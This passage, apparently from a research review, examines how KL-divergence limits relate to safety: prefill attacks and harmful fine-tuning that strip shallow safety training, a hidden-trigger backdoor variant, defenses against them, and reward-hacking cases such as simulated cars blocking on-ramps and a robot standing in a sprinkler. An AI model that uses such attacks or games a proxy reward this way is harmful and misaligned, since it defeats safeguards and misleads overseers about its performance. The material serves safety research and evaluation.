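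The same shortcut makes the protection easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained Llama's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 42% of the time. When they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. A policy could produce the same rise in harmful replies with a KL divergence of 3.3 nats on harmful requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, this adds only 0.03 nats to the average over all requests.

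Qi and colleagues therefore limited changes to token probabilities most tightly at the start of the reply. Their fine-tuning loss multiplies each token's usual training signal by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was under the original model. The factor shrinks faster when a parameter, b, is larger. They set b to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become 100 times more probable, the factor is 0.0002 with b at 2 and 0.77 with b at 0.1.

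The next table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The task scores measure overlap with a reference text for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies, ordinary | Harmful replies, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Training to obey every order | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
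| Harmful only after a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the reference model at five positions prevented most of the damage. Accuracy fell little except in mathematics, and Gemma's didn't fall even there. The remaining rates of harm are high for anyone with a strict limit, and the constraint doesn't help against a user who writes the start of the reply.

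To defend against that attack, Qi and colleagues trained the model on texts that begin as a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The attack's success rate with five supplied tokens fell from 42% to 2.8%, while the win rate on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. In this case, the model became safer by diverging further from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers.

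Later work explains the pattern and tries to change it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to models' tendency to continue what they have begun. Once a reply opens as a refusal, the later tokens hardly need to change, so they contribute little to training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and reports that this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at tokens 20 to 100. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer, and the divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions spreads over that assessment. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps a KL penalty but applies it only to the vocabulary words that matter most for safety, so that fine-tuning can change the others freely.

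### Similar choices, different situations

An agent can also make nearly the same choices as its reference model but lead to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy makes nearly the same choices, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

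As a simpler example, suppose a controller raises or lowers a level by one unit with equal probability, and training makes it choose "down" 51% of the time. The KL divergence from the original controller is 0.0002 nats per action. After 10,000 actions, the level is 200 units lower on average. Training has raised the probability of a drop of at least 200 units from about 2% to about 50%.

The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence. Their theorem assumes that, under the original policy, the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward. For any tuned policy that stays within situations and actions the original policy can reach,

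gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ) / r

where both gains are in standard deviations under the original policy. With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the theorem allows it to fall by 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on choices alone can't guarantee an improvement in every environment, whichever common divergence it uses.

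Much of the problem with KL comes from averaging it over steps. By the chain rule, the divergence between the distributions of situations that two policies reach can't exceed the sum of the divergences of all their actions so far. For the controller above, that sum is 2 nats, which is clearly large, whereas the average of 0.0002 nats per action looks negligible. A KL budget for the whole task therefore restricts where an agent can end up, though it still controls rare events poorly.

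Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster. The proxy for pandemic policy ignored some political costs. In a small grid world, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant looked watered. The chat setting used a large reward model as the true reward. Each figure is the median of five runs, and higher is better.

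| Setting | Original policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on situations and actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
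| Single-turn chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters shown in the "no penalty" column. For glucose, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing situations, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In the grid world, most of the improvement came from switching to chi-squared. In single-turn chat, comparing choices and comparing situations are equivalent, and the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

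These figures make every method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a developer normally can't observe true reward. The figures are also averages, so they don't show how often a patient's glucose became dangerous. An agent's divergence over situations has no simple formula, so the researchers had to train a second network to estimate it, and such a network may misjudge situations it has rarely seen.

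### Comparing models at equal divergence

In most of these experiments, divergence and harm changed together, so it is hard to tell how well one predicts the other. A more direct test would compare how often tuned models with the same divergence produce severely harmful outputs. Researchers could train copies of one model in different ways, such as on a harmless new task, on a flawed reward, and on narrowly harmful data with and without added examples of good behaviour. They would stop each run when its divergence over whole replies reached the same value, such as 5 nats, measured on a shared set of prompts that includes subjects outside the training data. Repeating this at 1 and 20 nats would show whether harm rises with divergence.

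The audit would need far more replies than the studies of emergent misalignment used for each question. Suppose two matched models each write 30,000 replies, and auditors find 30 severe outputs from one and three from the other. The 95% confidence interval for the first model's rate runs from about one in 1,500 to one in 700, and for the second from about one in 48,000 to one in 3,400. The intervals don't overlap, so the audit could detect a tenfold difference at these rates. People would have to check any automatic judge's verdicts. Each training method would also need several runs, because runs of the same method may differ.

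The researchers could then supply the first few tokens of a harmful answer, or fine-tune each model for a few more steps, and audit again. Two models with the same divergence and the same initial rate of harm may differ greatly in how easily that rate rises. If matched models regularly differed tenfold in either audit, developers could infer little about harm from a divergence limit. If their rates were similar and rose steadily with divergence, a developer could reasonably use divergence, which takes little compute to measure, as a warning sign between full audits.
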